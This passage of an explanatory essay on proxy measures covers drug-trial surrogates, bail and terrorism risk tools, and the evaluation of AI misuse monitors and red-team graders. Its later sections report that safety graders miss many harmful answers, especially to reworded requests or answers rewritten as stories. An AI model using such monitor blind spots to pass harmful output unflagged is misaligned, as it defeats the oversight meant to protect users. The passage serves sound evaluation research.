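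Later authors usually list four criteria, as in *Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events*. The treatment must affect the outcome, the treatment must affect the surrogate, the outcome must depend on the surrogate, and the surrogate must fully account for the treatment's effect on the outcome. The invented drug above meets all but the last. Among patients with few extra beats, 2% die on placebo and 8% on the drug, so the treatment still makes a difference among patients with the same surrogate result.

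A surrogate in this sense is valid only for a particular comparison of treatments. In Prentice's example, blood pressure might stand in for heart disease in a trial of blood-pressure drugs but probably not in a trial of cholesterol-lowering drugs. Similarly, tumour shrinkage could stand in for survival in trials of cancer drugs only if no treatment had a side effect that killed patients whose tumours had shrunk.

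The conditions are hard to meet even when a surrogate looks natural. Prentice considers using a diagnosis of advanced breast cancer in place of death from the disease, to get faster results from mammography trials. The definition of "advanced" has to be broad enough that the cancers it leaves out carry almost no risk of death, but strict enough that women with an advanced diagnosis face the same risk of death whether or not they had been screened. If screening finds "advanced" cancers at a more treatable stage, the second requirement fails.

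The criteria are also hard to apply. To check that a surrogate accounts for the whole effect of a treatment, researchers need a trial that measured the true outcome, which is what they hoped to avoid. If they find no significant effect beyond the surrogate, the trial may have been too small to detect one. The reporting guideline *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* calls the criteria conceptually important but of limited use in practice.

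Formal definitions of a surrogate also give less protection than they seem to. Prentice deliberately required only that the existence of an effect on the surrogate be linked to the existence of an effect on the outcome, because linking the sizes of the effects would have been much harder. *Criteria for surrogate end points*, which introduced the term "surrogate paradox", shows that the paradox can arise even with surrogates that satisfy several of these definitions.

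### Association across patients and across trials

Statisticians therefore began to use data from many trials to measure how well a surrogate predicts the outcome. *Informed decision-making* (Weir and Taylor, 2022), a review of these methods, describes two levels of association. A patient-level association means that patients with better surrogate results tend to have better outcomes. A trial-level association means that treatments that improve the surrogate more also tend to improve the outcome more.

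For the trial level, the analyst estimates two effects in each trial i, the treatment's effect on the surrogate, αᵢ, and its effect on the outcome, βᵢ. In the simplest version, the analyst then fits a line through the trials:

βᵢ = a + b × αᵢ + error

The trial-level R² is the share of the variation in the outcome effects that the surrogate effects explain. If it is close to 1, researchers can predict a new drug's effect on the outcome from its effect on the surrogate. A value close to 0 means the surrogate effect is almost useless for this prediction, even if the surrogate and the outcome are strongly associated across patients.

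The patient-level association can be equally strong for drugs that have very different effects on deaths. Three versions of the invented rhythm drug all reduce the number of patients with frequent extra beats from 500 to 100 per 1,000, but their side effects add 0, 3.2 and 6 percentage points, respectively, to every treated patient's risk of death. In every arm of every trial, patients with few extra beats have a risk of death eight percentage points lower than those with frequent ones, so the patient-level association is the same throughout. Yet the first drug prevents 32 deaths per 1,000 patients, the second has no net effect on deaths, and the third causes 28 extra deaths per 1,000.

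A single trial can't show whether a drug's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on the outcome, because it gives only one point on the graph, and a line of any slope can pass through one point. Two trials can't show how well a line fits, because a straight line always passes exactly through two points, so R² is 1 whatever the true relation is. Adding patients to a trial makes its point more precise but doesn't add another point. Analysts sometimes divide a large trial by hospital to get more points, but all the hospitals test the same drug, so this can't show whether the relation holds for a drug with different side effects.

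Some agencies set a minimum R² for accepting a surrogate. An alternative is the surrogate threshold effect, the smallest effect on the surrogate that would allow a confident prediction of a nonzero effect on the outcome. The threshold is small if the line fitted to the trial results is steep and the trials lie close to it. If the trials are widely scattered, the threshold may be larger than any drug has achieved, which leaves the surrogate of little use even though the correlation is real.

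These distinctions matter because regulators license many drugs on surrogate results, and health services must then decide whether to pay for them. Weir and Taylor quote NICE, which advises England's health service on these decisions, as saying that patient-level association alone is not sufficient, especially when it comes from a single trial. They recommend that agencies make more use of conditional approvals and reassess each drug when results arrive from trials that measure patient-relevant outcomes. Agencies can then act on the surrogate now while still collecting evidence that could show it was wrong.

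### The surrogate index

One response to a weak surrogate is to use several at once. The surrogate index, which the economist Susan Athey and colleagues developed, combines many short-term measures into a prediction of a long-term outcome. Analysts first use historical data, in which both have been recorded, to estimate

μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

μ is the average long-term outcome Y for people with short-term results s and starting characteristics x. Researchers then run a new experiment, measure only the short-term results, and compute μ for everyone. The predicted long-term effect is the average μ in the treated group minus the average μ in the control group.

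Suppose a subscription service has found from past users that the chance of still subscribing after a year is 20%, plus 10 points for each week the user was active in the first month, minus 5 points for each complaint. In an experiment with a new design, treated users average 2.5 active weeks and 0.4 complaints, and untreated users average 2.0 weeks and 0.2 complaints. The index is 43% for treated users and 39% for untreated users, so the company would predict a four-point gain without waiting a year.

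*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists two assumptions this needs besides proper randomisation. Surrogacy, which comes from Prentice, means that treated and untreated people with the same short-term results and starting characteristics have the same long-term prospects. Comparability means that short-term and long-term results are related in the same way in the historical data and the new experiment. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) describes both as forms of stability, since the link must not change between treatment and control, or between old experiments and new ones. The subscription service would violate surrogacy if its new design kept people active with reminders that annoyed them. It would violate comparability if a cheaper competitor had appeared since it collected the historical data.

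Adding more short-term measures helps with surrogacy, because the treatment then has fewer ways to affect the outcome without affecting the measures. It does not necessarily help with hidden common causes. For example, enthusiastic users are active early and also stay longer, so part of the historical link between early activity and retention reflects enthusiasm, which a new design may not change. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that an index which ignores such confounding overestimates long-term effects. In 1987, an index based on heart-attack survivors who had never taken rhythm drugs could have had the same kind of error, even with more heartbeats recorded.

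Companies can reduce this problem by learning the link from past experiments instead of from users' ordinary behaviour. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), which reports on industry practice, distinguishes indices based on experiments from those based on observation. The method in *Many Hands Make Light Work* uses only the average results of past experiments, much as medical researchers do when they compare effects across trials. It relaxes both assumptions, but it needs at least as many past experiments as there are short-term measurements, and typically many more. A large website may have run enough experiments, but medical researchers often have not, because each one may take years and thousands of patients.

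### Antibodies as a surrogate for protection

Vaccine researchers have had more success. They use "correlates of protection", which are measured immune responses that predict protection, and regulators accept some of these in place of counting infections. For hepatitis B, the usual threshold is 10 milli-international units of antibody per millilitre of blood. For influenza, researchers often use a titre of 1:40, meaning blood serum still blocks the virus in a standard test after fortyfold dilution. In adults, this titre is associated with roughly half the risk of infection. SecureBio's proposed "correlates of uplift" would have a similar role for AI benchmarks.

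The evidence for these thresholds goes beyond correlation. Antibodies can bind to a virus and stop it from entering cells, so they are plausibly part of how vaccines protect people. Researchers have also tested this directly. Injections of antibodies from immune donors protect people recently exposed to hepatitis B, even though the recipients' own immune systems have not responded. The rhythm drugs had no comparable support, because no one had shown that removing the extra beats, by any means, kept patients alive. Trials and field studies had also compared antibody levels with infections before regulators began to rely on the levels alone.

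Even so, showing that antibodies account for all of a vaccine's effect is hard. *Assessing correlates of protection in vaccine trials* adapts Prentice's criteria to vaccines and deals with a problem that arises when a vaccine works very well. Suppose 200 of 10,000 people on placebo fall ill, but only ten of 10,000 vaccinated people do. Ten cases are too few to show much about how risk varies with antibody level among the vaccinated. Comparing vaccinated people with the placebo group doesn't solve this, because almost everyone with high antibodies has had the vaccine and almost everyone without them has not. Researchers then cannot separate the antibodies' contribution from anything else the vaccine does, such as preparing other immune cells.

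These other effects are one reason why thresholds stop predicting protection. Years after a hepatitis B vaccination, many people's antibodies have fallen below 10 units, but most of these people remain protected because their immune systems remember the virus and respond quickly. A low reading therefore means something different for them than for someone who never responded to the vaccine. The live influenza vaccine, given as a nasal spray, can protect children without raising blood antibodies as much as an injection does, partly because it produces immunity in the nose. The 1:40 threshold would therefore underestimate its protection.

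The virus can also change. When the Omicron variant of COVID-19 spread in late 2021, many people were infected despite having antibody levels that had gone with good protection against earlier variants, although vaccinated people kept much of their protection against severe illness. The laboratory test still measured antibodies to the original virus accurately, but the same result now meant less protection against infection. Researchers could detect the change within weeks because infections were common and health services were counting them.

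## Bail and terrorism risk tools: when acting on a test hides its errors

Health services could see the antibody thresholds stop working because vaccinating people does not hide whether they later fall ill, but a bail decision can hide the outcome that a risk tool predicts. Soon after an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant may go home until the trial. Many courts give the judge a score from a risk tool, which estimates how likely the defendant is to miss court or commit a crime if released. If the judge detains the defendant, nobody learns whether that person would have done either.

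*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) named this difficulty. A label is the recorded outcome of a case, and labels are selective when they exist only for cases where a decision-maker chose not to act. Courts have labels only for the defendants they released.

Suppose four of ten defendants would offend if released. A risk tool flags three of those four, and also two of the other six. Two judges each hear all ten cases and detain four people. The first judge follows the tool and detains three flagged people who would have offended and one who would not. The second relies on what she sees in the courtroom. She detains the would-be offender the tool missed and three people who would not have offended, two of whom the tool had flagged.

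| | All ten defendants | The six released by the first judge | The six released by the second judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, would offend | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Flagged, would not offend | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Not flagged, would offend | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Not flagged, would not offend | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Sensitivity | 75% | 0% | 100% |
| Specificity | 67% | 80% | 100% |

The same tool looks worthless in the first judge's records and perfect in the second's. A million cases handled the same way would give the same misleading percentages. The first judge also jailed a flagged person who would have done nothing wrong, and no record will ever show that error.

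Analysts can try to fill in the missing outcomes, usually by borrowing them from released defendants with similar files. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) applies five methods of this kind to models that predict failure to appear in court, and notes that all such methods depend on assumptions nobody can verify. A judge may have noticed something the file omits, such as a relative who promised to bring the defendant back. Detained defendants may then be riskier than released ones with identical files.

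Complete files would not always solve the problem either. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that if judges never release a certain kind of defendant, there are no outcomes from similar released defendants to learn from. Money also affects who goes free. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that a judge often sets bail, and the defendant pays it or stays in jail.

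### Comparing lenient and strict judges

Lakkaraju and colleagues avoid guessing with a method they call contraction, which relies on some judges releasing more people than others. Suppose a lenient judge and a strict judge each receive 100 cases at random. The lenient judge releases 90 defendants, of whom 18 miss court. The strict judge releases 70, of whom 12 miss court. The analyst ranks the lenient judge's 90 by the algorithm's score and treats the riskiest 20 as detained. If ten of those 20 missed court, so did eight of the remaining 70. At the same release rate, using the algorithm would therefore result in eight missed court dates per 100 cases, compared with 12 for the strict judge.

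This comparison uses only observed outcomes. However, it tests the lenient judge and the algorithm together, because the judge removed ten people before the algorithm ranked anyone. It also can't test the algorithm at a release rate above 90%. Lakkaraju and colleagues tried the method on data from health care and insurance as well as criminal justice.

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) used differences between judges in a much larger analysis of roughly 750,000 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. In one simulation, the algorithm reduced crime by up to 24.7% without changing the share of defendants in jail. Alternatively, it reduced jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. "Crime" here mainly means failure to appear in court, since New York law required judges to consider only that risk.

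Contraction alone cannot produce these figures. If the jailing rate stays the same, the algorithm must release one person the judges detained for every extra person it detains, and nobody knows how those newly released people would have behaved. Kleinberg and colleagues estimated their behavior from released defendants with similar files, then used differences between judges to check how far hidden information might have skewed the estimates. The contraction comparison is therefore firmer evidence than the headline percentages, although it applies to a narrower question.

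Both analyses assume that cases reach judges more or less at random. Kleinberg and colleagues compared judges who worked in the same courthouse at similar times, when the rota largely determined which judge heard a case. If strict judges had received more dangerous defendants, their failure rates would have looked worse for reasons unrelated to their judgement.

Economists also use differences in judges' leniency to estimate how detention affects defendants. This requires further assumptions, including that judges broadly agree on who is riskier, so that a strict judge detains everyone a lenient judge would. *A Sharp Test for the Judge Leniency Design* (2024) checks these assumptions on 331,971 Philadelphia cases randomly assigned to eight magistrates. Its test rejected them for three of four types of offence, all except a category of assault. It did not reject them when it pooled all the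 cases, so a check on pooled data can evidently miss failures within it. Contraction does not need judges to agree on who is riskier, so this result does not undermine it directly.

A randomised trial can go further. D’Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, explains a method by Ben-Michael and colleagues in which judges see the tool's recommendation in a random half of cases. Here are invented results for 1,000 cases in each half:

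| | Judge alone | Judge with tool |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 700 | 720 |
| Released and offended | 105 | 100 |
| Released and did not offend | 595 | 620 |

Because cases were split at random, both halves contain about the same number of people who would not offend if released. The judges with the tool released 25 more of these people, so they wrongly detained about 25 fewer. This difference can be estimated without knowing the total number of wrongful detentions in either half. The method works only if a defendant's behaviour depends on the judge's decision, not on how the judge reached it or what happened to other defendants.

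The trial can't measure so precisely what would happen if the tool made the decisions alone. The uncertain cases are those that a judge detained and the tool would release. In the ten-person example, the tool would have released two people whom the second judge detained, and her records can't show whether neither, one or both would have offended. D'Amour gives the width of the resulting uncertainty as

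U − L = (1 + ℓ) × Pr(judge detains, tool releases)

Here U and L are the highest and lowest possible differences in average loss per case between the tool and the judge. A missed offender counts as a loss of 1 and a wrongful detention as a loss of ℓ. Each uncertain person is either a missed offender or an avoided wrongful detention, so the width of the range depends on the sum of the two losses. With ℓ = 1 and two uncertain people out of ten, the range from L to U is 0.4 wide. Combining both halves of a trial narrows the range more than contraction, which compares the tool with only the most lenient judges.

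### When the label records something else

Courts want to know who will commit another crime, but their records usually show who was rearrested. Suppose 30% of released defendants reoffend in each of two districts, and the police catch two-thirds of the reoffenders in the heavily patrolled district but only one-third in the other. The rearrest rates are then 20% and 10%. A tool that predicts those rates is perfectly calibrated to rearrest, yet it rates defendants in the first district as twice as risky even though defendants in both districts are equally likely to reoffend. Checking the tool against more rearrest records would only confirm its predictions.

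*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* shows that giving a risk tool more information can make it worse. Adding a defendant's neighbourhood may improve predictions of arrest, because it indicates where the police patrol, but make predictions of actual crime less accurate.

Researchers seldom have a better label to expose this kind of error. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) had one in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, which studied an algorithm that selects patients for extra care. The algorithm uses a year of insurance claims, but not the patient's race, to predict the cost of the patient's care the next year. Health systems use the prediction as a measure of how ill the patient will be. By industry estimates, they apply tools of this type to about 200 million Americans a year.

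The team obtained the scores and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The score was well calibrated as a prediction of cost for both groups. At the median score, Black patients later cost $5,147 on average and White patients $4,995. But Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, above which the hospital automatically identified patients for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8.

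Both results hold because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. The difference was $1,801 a year for patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Poorer access to care and lower trust in doctors are among the likely reasons. Accurate predictions of cost therefore understated how ill Black patients were.

Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the margin. This raised the Black share of patients above the cut-off from 17.7% to 46.5%. They also trained new algorithms that differed only in the label they were trained to predict. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-scoring patients when the label was cost and 26.7% when it was the number of chronic conditions that flared up. The usual accuracy figures showed little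 of this difference, since all the new algorithms predicted each other's labels reasonably well.

A count of diagnosed conditions is also an imperfect label, because patients who rarely see a doctor receive fewer diagnoses. This would tend to hide illness among Black patients, so the real gap may be larger. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings showed the same pattern as the count, which makes the finding more convincing. Obermeyer and colleagues also checked that the care programme had not itself changed patients' health much. If it had, acting on the score would have changed the outcome they used to judge the score.

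### Terrorism risk tools

Terrorism risk tools have both selective and imperfect labels, and far fewer cases to learn from than bail tools. Two of the best known are VERA-2R, a revised version of the Violent Extremism Risk Assessment, and ERG22+, the Extremism Risk Guidance developed by the prison and probation service in England and Wales. VERA-2R has 34 main indicators, covering areas such as beliefs, social contacts, training and motivation. ERG22+ has 22 factors, grouped under engagement with a cause, intent to cause harm and capability to do so. The plus sign means that assessors can add anything else that seems relevant.

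With either tool, a trained assessor uses interviews and files to rate each item, then writes an overall judgement, an approach known as structured professional judgement. The tools don't convert the ratings into a probability, so their calibration can't be checked.

Testing whether the judgements predict attacks would require data on many people who later carried out attacks. Only a few per cent of people released after terrorism offences in England and Wales are later convicted of another. Suppose researchers followed 200 released prisoners, six of whom reoffended, and assessors had rated four of the six as high risk. The estimated sensitivity would be 67%, with a 95% confidence interval from 22% to 96%. Most of the six offences might also be less serious than an attack, such as possessing banned material.

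Reconviction figures can also miss the worst cases. Usman Khan, who left prison in 2018 after a terrorism sentence, killed two people near London Bridge in 2019. Police shot him dead, so he could never be reconvicted. Authorities also keep many of the people they consider most dangerous in prison or under close watch, which, like pretrial detention, hides what they would have done without those restrictions.

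Validation studies have therefore measured other things, such as whether different assessors give the same person similar ratings. In an early study of the original VERA, two raters applied it to five known terrorists and showed good agreement. But like the radiologists in the asbestos study, assessors can agree and all be wrong.

Other studies examine a tool's internal structure, meaning whether its ratings group together as the design implies. When researchers analysed ERG22+ ratings of convicted Islamist extremists in England and Wales, the factors fell into five groups rather than the intended three. This result helps with revising the tool and gives some evidence about what the factors measure. But even if the factors had fallen into the intended three groups, that would not have shown that any of the groups predicted violence.

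Researchers also compare the factors with the histories of known offenders. These histories can support including a factor, but researchers can't estimate specificity from them. Even if most convicted terrorists had a grievance and extremist friends, a sample of only offenders doesn't show how many people with the same grievance and friends never hurt anyone. Researchers could learn more by comparing violent extremists with non-violent people who hold similar views, although they would still be looking back from a known outcome.

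Together, these studies support using the tools to organise information about someone who has already offended, but not to claim that a person rated high risk is likely to attack. Many practitioners accept this and say the tools were never meant for prediction. They use them to understand why a person offended, choose treatment and plan supervision. They also argue that the realistic alternative is unstructured judgement, which is harder to question because the assessor doesn't have to explain which facts mattered.

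That defence is reasonable when an assessment is used to plan treatment, but much weaker when a court relies on it to decide whether someone stays in prison. Australian courts can keep terrorist offenders in prison after their sentences end, and experts have used VERA-2R in those proceedings. In 2020 Corner and Taylor of the Australian National University reviewed VERA-2R and Radar, an Australian tool, for Australia's Department of Home Affairs. They concluded that the evidence for the tools' factors was too weak to expect either tool to predict better than chance.

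### Refused requests and banned accounts

When an AI model refuses a request or its developer bans an account, the developer cannot observe what the user would have done with the answer, just as a judge who denies bail cannot observe what the defendant would have done if released. A record with no attacks could therefore come from a misuse monitor that stopped every attacker, or from one that blocked only curious students in a month when nobody was planning an attack. The available label is usually a grader's opinion that the request looked harmful, which is a proxy for harm much as rearrest is a proxy for crime.

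Unlike a detained defendant, a refused user can try again, and the developer can see whether the user rephrases the request or gives up. But rephrasing is weak evidence of harmful intent, because a frustrated student may do it too.

Random audits can recover some of the missing information. In the safest kind, reviewers read a random sample of the conversations that the monitor allowed. This adds no danger, because the users already have the answers, and it gives an estimate of how much the monitor misses by the reviewers' standards. However, it reduces users' privacy and takes a lot of labour. If one conversation in 100,000 is malicious, reviewers have to read about a million to find ten.

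To learn about mistaken refusals, the developer would have to answer some randomly chosen requests that it would normally refuse. Lenders do something similar when they approve a few doubtful applicants to find out who repays. IBM Research (2021) describes a way to balance the losses from such decisions against the information they provide. An accepted case earns 1 − c if it succeeds and −c if it fails, where c is the cost of accepting it, and a rejected case earns nothing. The system chooses whom to accept to maximise total earnings over time, giving less weight to later earnings.

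This is sensible when failures are tolerable. Suppose one in 10,000 refused requests would lead to harm if answered. To observe ten harmful cases, the developer would have to answer about 100,000 of these requests and would help cause the harm in all ten. A company might accept that for spam, but nobody could justify it for biological weapons. Even then, the developer would see only the conversation unless victims or the police reported what happened next.

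Phasing in a safeguard is easier to defend. A developer planning to introduce a stricter monitor could apply it to randomly chosen accounts first and to the rest a few weeks later. As in the trial with judges, it could then estimate the difference in mistakes between the old and new monitors without knowing the total for either. It would need a way to find out about misuse by users the monitors didn't stop, such as fraud complaints. The main drawback is that some accounts keep the weaker monitor for longer, which matters little if the developer would have introduced the new one gradually anyway.

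Such a trial could still make the new monitor look more effective than it is, because people it blocks may open accounts that still have the old one, raising misuse in the comparison group. Assigning whole countries instead of accounts would reduce this problem but leave few units to compare. The trial could also miss rare harms. If none occurs among 100,000 accounts, the true rate could still be about three in 100,000, which would mean 3,000 cases on a service with 100 million accounts.

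Developers that use human reviewers could also apply the comparison between judges to their reviewers. Some reviewers will ban more readily than others. If the developer assigns flagged accounts to reviewers at random, it can use the accounts that lenient reviewers leave open to estimate what stricter reviewers' bans might have prevented. This adds no risk and could work for spam or fraud. It can't help with an account that every reviewer would ban, such as one whose owner asks for help making a nerve agent, just as contraction can't help with defendants whom no judge releases.

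## Red-team tests of AI models: imperfect graders and clean results

In a red-team test, evaluators write dangerous requests and send them to a model, so its developer can learn how it answers them without waiting for real users. Two widely used sets of prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, contain 520 and 400 requests. A grader labels each answer harmful or harmless, and the evaluators report the share labeled harmful as the model's harm rate. The grader can be a person but is usually another AI model, because some tests produce tens of thousands of answers.

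The grader judges the answer, not the request. If someone asks for bomb-making instructions and the model refuses, the answer is harmless. *Who Judges the Judges?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a request that looks innocent can also draw out a harmful answer.

A grader works like a medical screening test. The condition it screens for is a harmful answer, and the reference standard is usually the judgement of careful human readers. The base rate is the share of answers that are harmful, which is what the evaluators want to know.

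### Correcting the harm rate

Let π be the true share of harmful answers, f the share that the grader flags, and Se and Sp the grader's sensitivity and specificity. Then:

f = π × Se + (1 − π) × (1 − Sp)

The first term covers the harmful answers that the grader catches, and the second covers the harmless ones that it flags by mistake. Solving for π gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

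π = (f + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

If a grader with 80% sensitivity and 98% specificity flags 3% of answers, the estimated true rate is 0.01/0.78, or about 1.3%. In a test with 10,000 answers, about 128 would be harmful, and the grader would catch about 103 of them. It would also flag about 197 harmless ones, so about two-thirds of its 300 flags would be wrong. If the specificity were 97%, false positives alone would account for all 300 flags, and the estimate would be zero. At 96%, the estimate would be negative.

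Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply the correction to AI graders in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* and show that the raw rate can be too high or too low. For the grader in the example, the flagged rate overstates harm when the true rate is below about 9% and understates it above that.

They also derive the uncertainty of the corrected rate. In the notation used here, its variance is approximately:

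[f(1 − f)/n + (1 − π)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + π² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

n is the number of graded answers, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of harmless and harmful answers that people have labelled to measure the grader's errors. Suppose n is 10,000, the 98% specificity comes from 200 harmless answers, and the 80% sensitivity comes from 100 harmful ones. The 95% interval for the true rate then runs from zero to about 3.8%. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the specificity, which was estimated from four mistakes in 200 answers. Grading more answers would barely help, but labelling 2,000 harmless answers instead of 200 would narrow the interval to between about 0.4% and 2.2%. Lee and colleagues therefore recommend a small pilot, followed by more labels for whichever type of answer contributes more to the uncertainty.

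Few evaluators have that many labels. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which is about peer review rather than harm, used GPT-5.4 to decide whether two reviewers of a scientific paper had made similar points. The model correctly classified 91 of the 94 dissimilar pairs, a specificity of 96.8%, so the researchers set the corrected rate to zero whenever it flagged fewer than 3.2% of pairs. But with only three mistakes in the sample, the true error rate could be anywhere from about 0.7% to 9%, which makes the 3.2% cut-off just as uncertain.

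### How often AI graders are wrong

Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, compared four openly available graders with the majority verdict of three people on 100 answers, half of them harmful. Yang and colleagues tested seven graders on about 35,000 answers in Chinese, to requests that the team had reworded to disguise their intent. These are some of the results:

| Study | Grader | Harmful answers missed | Harmless answers flagged |
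|---|---|---|---|
| Eiras and colleagues | WildGuard | 2% | 12% |
| Eiras and colleagues | Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 12% |
| Eiras and colleagues | HarmBench grader | 12% | 22% |
| Eiras and colleagues | ShieldGemma | 50% | 10% |
| Yang and colleagues | YuFeng-XGuard | 36% | 12% |
| Yang and colleagues | Llama Guard 4 | 57% | 8% |
| Yang and colleagues | PolyGuard | 57% | 69% |
| Yang and colleagues | WildGuard | 77% | 3% |

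WildGuard missed 2% of harmful answers in the first study and more than 75% in the second. The studies differ in language, subject and how hard the requests were to recognise, so we can't tell which difference mattered most. But a grader's accuracy on one set of answers is clearly a poor guide to its accuracy on another. Even a change of style can reduce accuracy. When Eiras and colleagues had a model rewrite the answers as stories, the human labels did not change, but the share of harmful answers that the HarmBench grader missed rose from 12% to 36%.

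In the Chinese study, about 20% of the answers were harmful according to the reference labels. An evaluator using WildGuard would have reported about 7%, and one using PolyGuard about 64%. PolyGuard did worse than chance, flagging harmless answers more often than harmful ones. The reference labels may also be wrong. Three AI models labelled every answer, a fourth settled their disagreements, and human experts checked only samples, including a fifth of the answers on which the first three models agreed. For most answers, the study therefore measures whether the tested graders agree with other AI models.

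*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) uses human labels for all 6,642 answers it studies and reports that four graders did only slightly better than chance. But the sample was unusually hard, because people labelled only answers that a fifth grader had already flagged as harmful. They considered just 1,437 of these harmful, or 22%. (The paper prints the percentages for harmful and harmless the wrong way round.) One grader had therefore already misjudged every harmless answer in the sample, and ordinary refusals would be easier to recognise. The study also can't show how many harmful answers the fifth grader missed, because nobody labelled the answers it didn't flag.

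Rewording a grader's instructions can also change the result, even when the grading model stays the same. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, gave the model Claude Sonnet 4.6 twelve differently worded sets of grading instructions, all with the same definition of harm. The measured harm rate for DeepSeek V3 ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, while the rate for GPT-4.1 stayed between 3.2% and 5.2%. Copyright requests caused the largest swings, but even the rate for chemical and biological requests, which averaged only 5.5%, varied by 4.3 percentage points. Zhang had no human labels, so the experiment can't show which wording was most accurate.

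### Estimating errors from a small labelled set

Since published error rates transfer so poorly, evaluators do better to have people label some answers from their own test, but they have to choose those answers carefully. For *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), a paper on training models to be safer, two of the researchers labelled 100 answers that GPT-4o-mini had flagged as harmful and 100 that it had cleared. One of the flagged answers was harmless, and 13 of the cleared ones were harmful.

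The grader's sensitivity on a whole test can't be read directly from this sample, because half of the sample consists of flagged answers, which is rarely true of a whole test. In the sample, the grader caught 99 of 112 harmful answers, or 88%. If it flags 100 answers out of 1,000, and the same shares of flagged and cleared answers are harmful as in the sample, then 99 of the flagged answers and 117 of the 900 cleared ones are harmful. Its sensitivity is then 46%, and the true harm rate is 21.6% instead of the reported 10%. The sample directly measures the two predictive values, which are enough to correct the harm rate for the test from which the answers came.

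*SARSteer* (2025), which concerns models that accept spoken input, found a grader with the opposite bias. It missed only three of 186 harmful answers but flagged 43 of 314 harmless ones. Both papers conclude that their grader's errors make their own safety improvements look smaller than they are. This is correct if the grader has the same error rates on the old and the new model. The false flags then cancel out of the comparison:

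f_A − f_B = (Se + Sp − 1) × (π_A − π_B)

The first bracket is below one for any imperfect grader, so the measured gap is smaller than the real one whether the grader is too strict or too lenient. However, safety training also changes how a model writes, which can affect the grader's accuracy.

Suppose a grader has 98% specificity on two models but catches 80% of model A's harmful answers and only 50% of model B's. If A's true harm rate is 5% and B's is 7%, the grader flags 5.9% of A's answers and 5.4% of B's. Correcting both figures with the error rates measured on A gives estimated harm rates of 5.0% for A and 4.3% for B, so the more harmful model looks safer. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found such a reversal in real data, although those graders were marking exam answers as right or wrong. On biology questions, one grader's sensitivity plus specificity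 minus 1 was 0.18 on one model's answers and 0.53 on another's. In Fiedler's simulations, correcting with borrowed error rates was sometimes worse than not correcting at all.

Fiedler's preferred remedy is to label some answers from every model and combine the two kinds of evidence:

estimate = h + λ × (f_all − f_labelled)

Here h is the harm rate that people found in the labelled answers, and the bracket is the share of answers the grader flags in the whole test minus the share it flags in the labelled set. If people find 2% harmful, and the grader flags 4% of the labelled answers but only 3% of all answers, the labelled ones were probably somewhat more harmful than average. With λ = 0.5, the estimate falls to 1.5%. Analysts choose λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. For a useless grader, λ is close to zero, which leaves only the human labels. This method requires the labelled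 answers to be representative of the test. When they are not, for example because harmful answers are more common in the labelled set, Lee and colleagues prefer the Rogan-Gladen correction, but that requires the grader's error rates to be the same in the labelled set and the whole test.

### When graders agree and when experts do not

Evaluators with several graders could try to do without human labels by using latent class analysis, as the French team did for *Campylobacter* tests. But that method can give wrong results when the graders share errors, and there are many reasons AI graders might make the same mistakes. Developers build several of them from the same families of models and train them on similar examples, so they may learn the same shortcuts. One such shortcut is treating an alarming topic as a sign of harm, which led the grader in *SARSteer* to flag harmless answers.

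The evidence suggests that graders often make the same errors. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reported types of request on which the graders were almost unanimous but mostly wrong. One grader's accuracy was 54% overall but 17% on answers that all the others had misjudged. If the graders' errors were unrelated, its accuracy on those answers would have been near 54%, unless all the graders leaned towards flagging answers as harmful or all leaned towards clearing them. In the study by Yang and colleagues, two types of reworded request produced by far the highest shares of harmful answers, and no grader caught more than about a quarter of the harmful answers to either type. Latent class analysis would probably classify most of those answers as harmless, because all the graders had cleared them.

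Human experts can expose such errors if they agree with one another. In *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests covering chemical and biological misuse, three experts gave very similar scores. The AI grader ranked the answers in roughly the same order, but on a 100-point scale it scored the models' resistance to harmful requests 23.8 points higher than the experts did, and the harmfulness of their answers 18.4 points higher. Jin and colleagues therefore use the grader to rank models, not to measure absolute risk.

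More labels cannot settle a disagreement among experts about what counts as unsafe. Yang and colleagues count an accurate translation of a French sentence praising smoking as unsafe because it contains no health warning. Another panel could reasonably call the translation harmless, and the same grader would then have a different sensitivity. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) finds that AI graders, too, are less reliable on questions such as financial advice than on explicit content such as violence.

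Yang and colleagues exclude 465 disputed answers, 1.2% of the total, from their rates. That makes little difference when 20% of answers are harmful, but it would matter a great deal if the rate were one in 1,000. Evaluators could report a range instead. If experts agree that ten answers in 1,000 are harmful and disagree about another 20, the harm rate is between 1% and 3%, depending on how harm is defined.

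### What a clean result rules out

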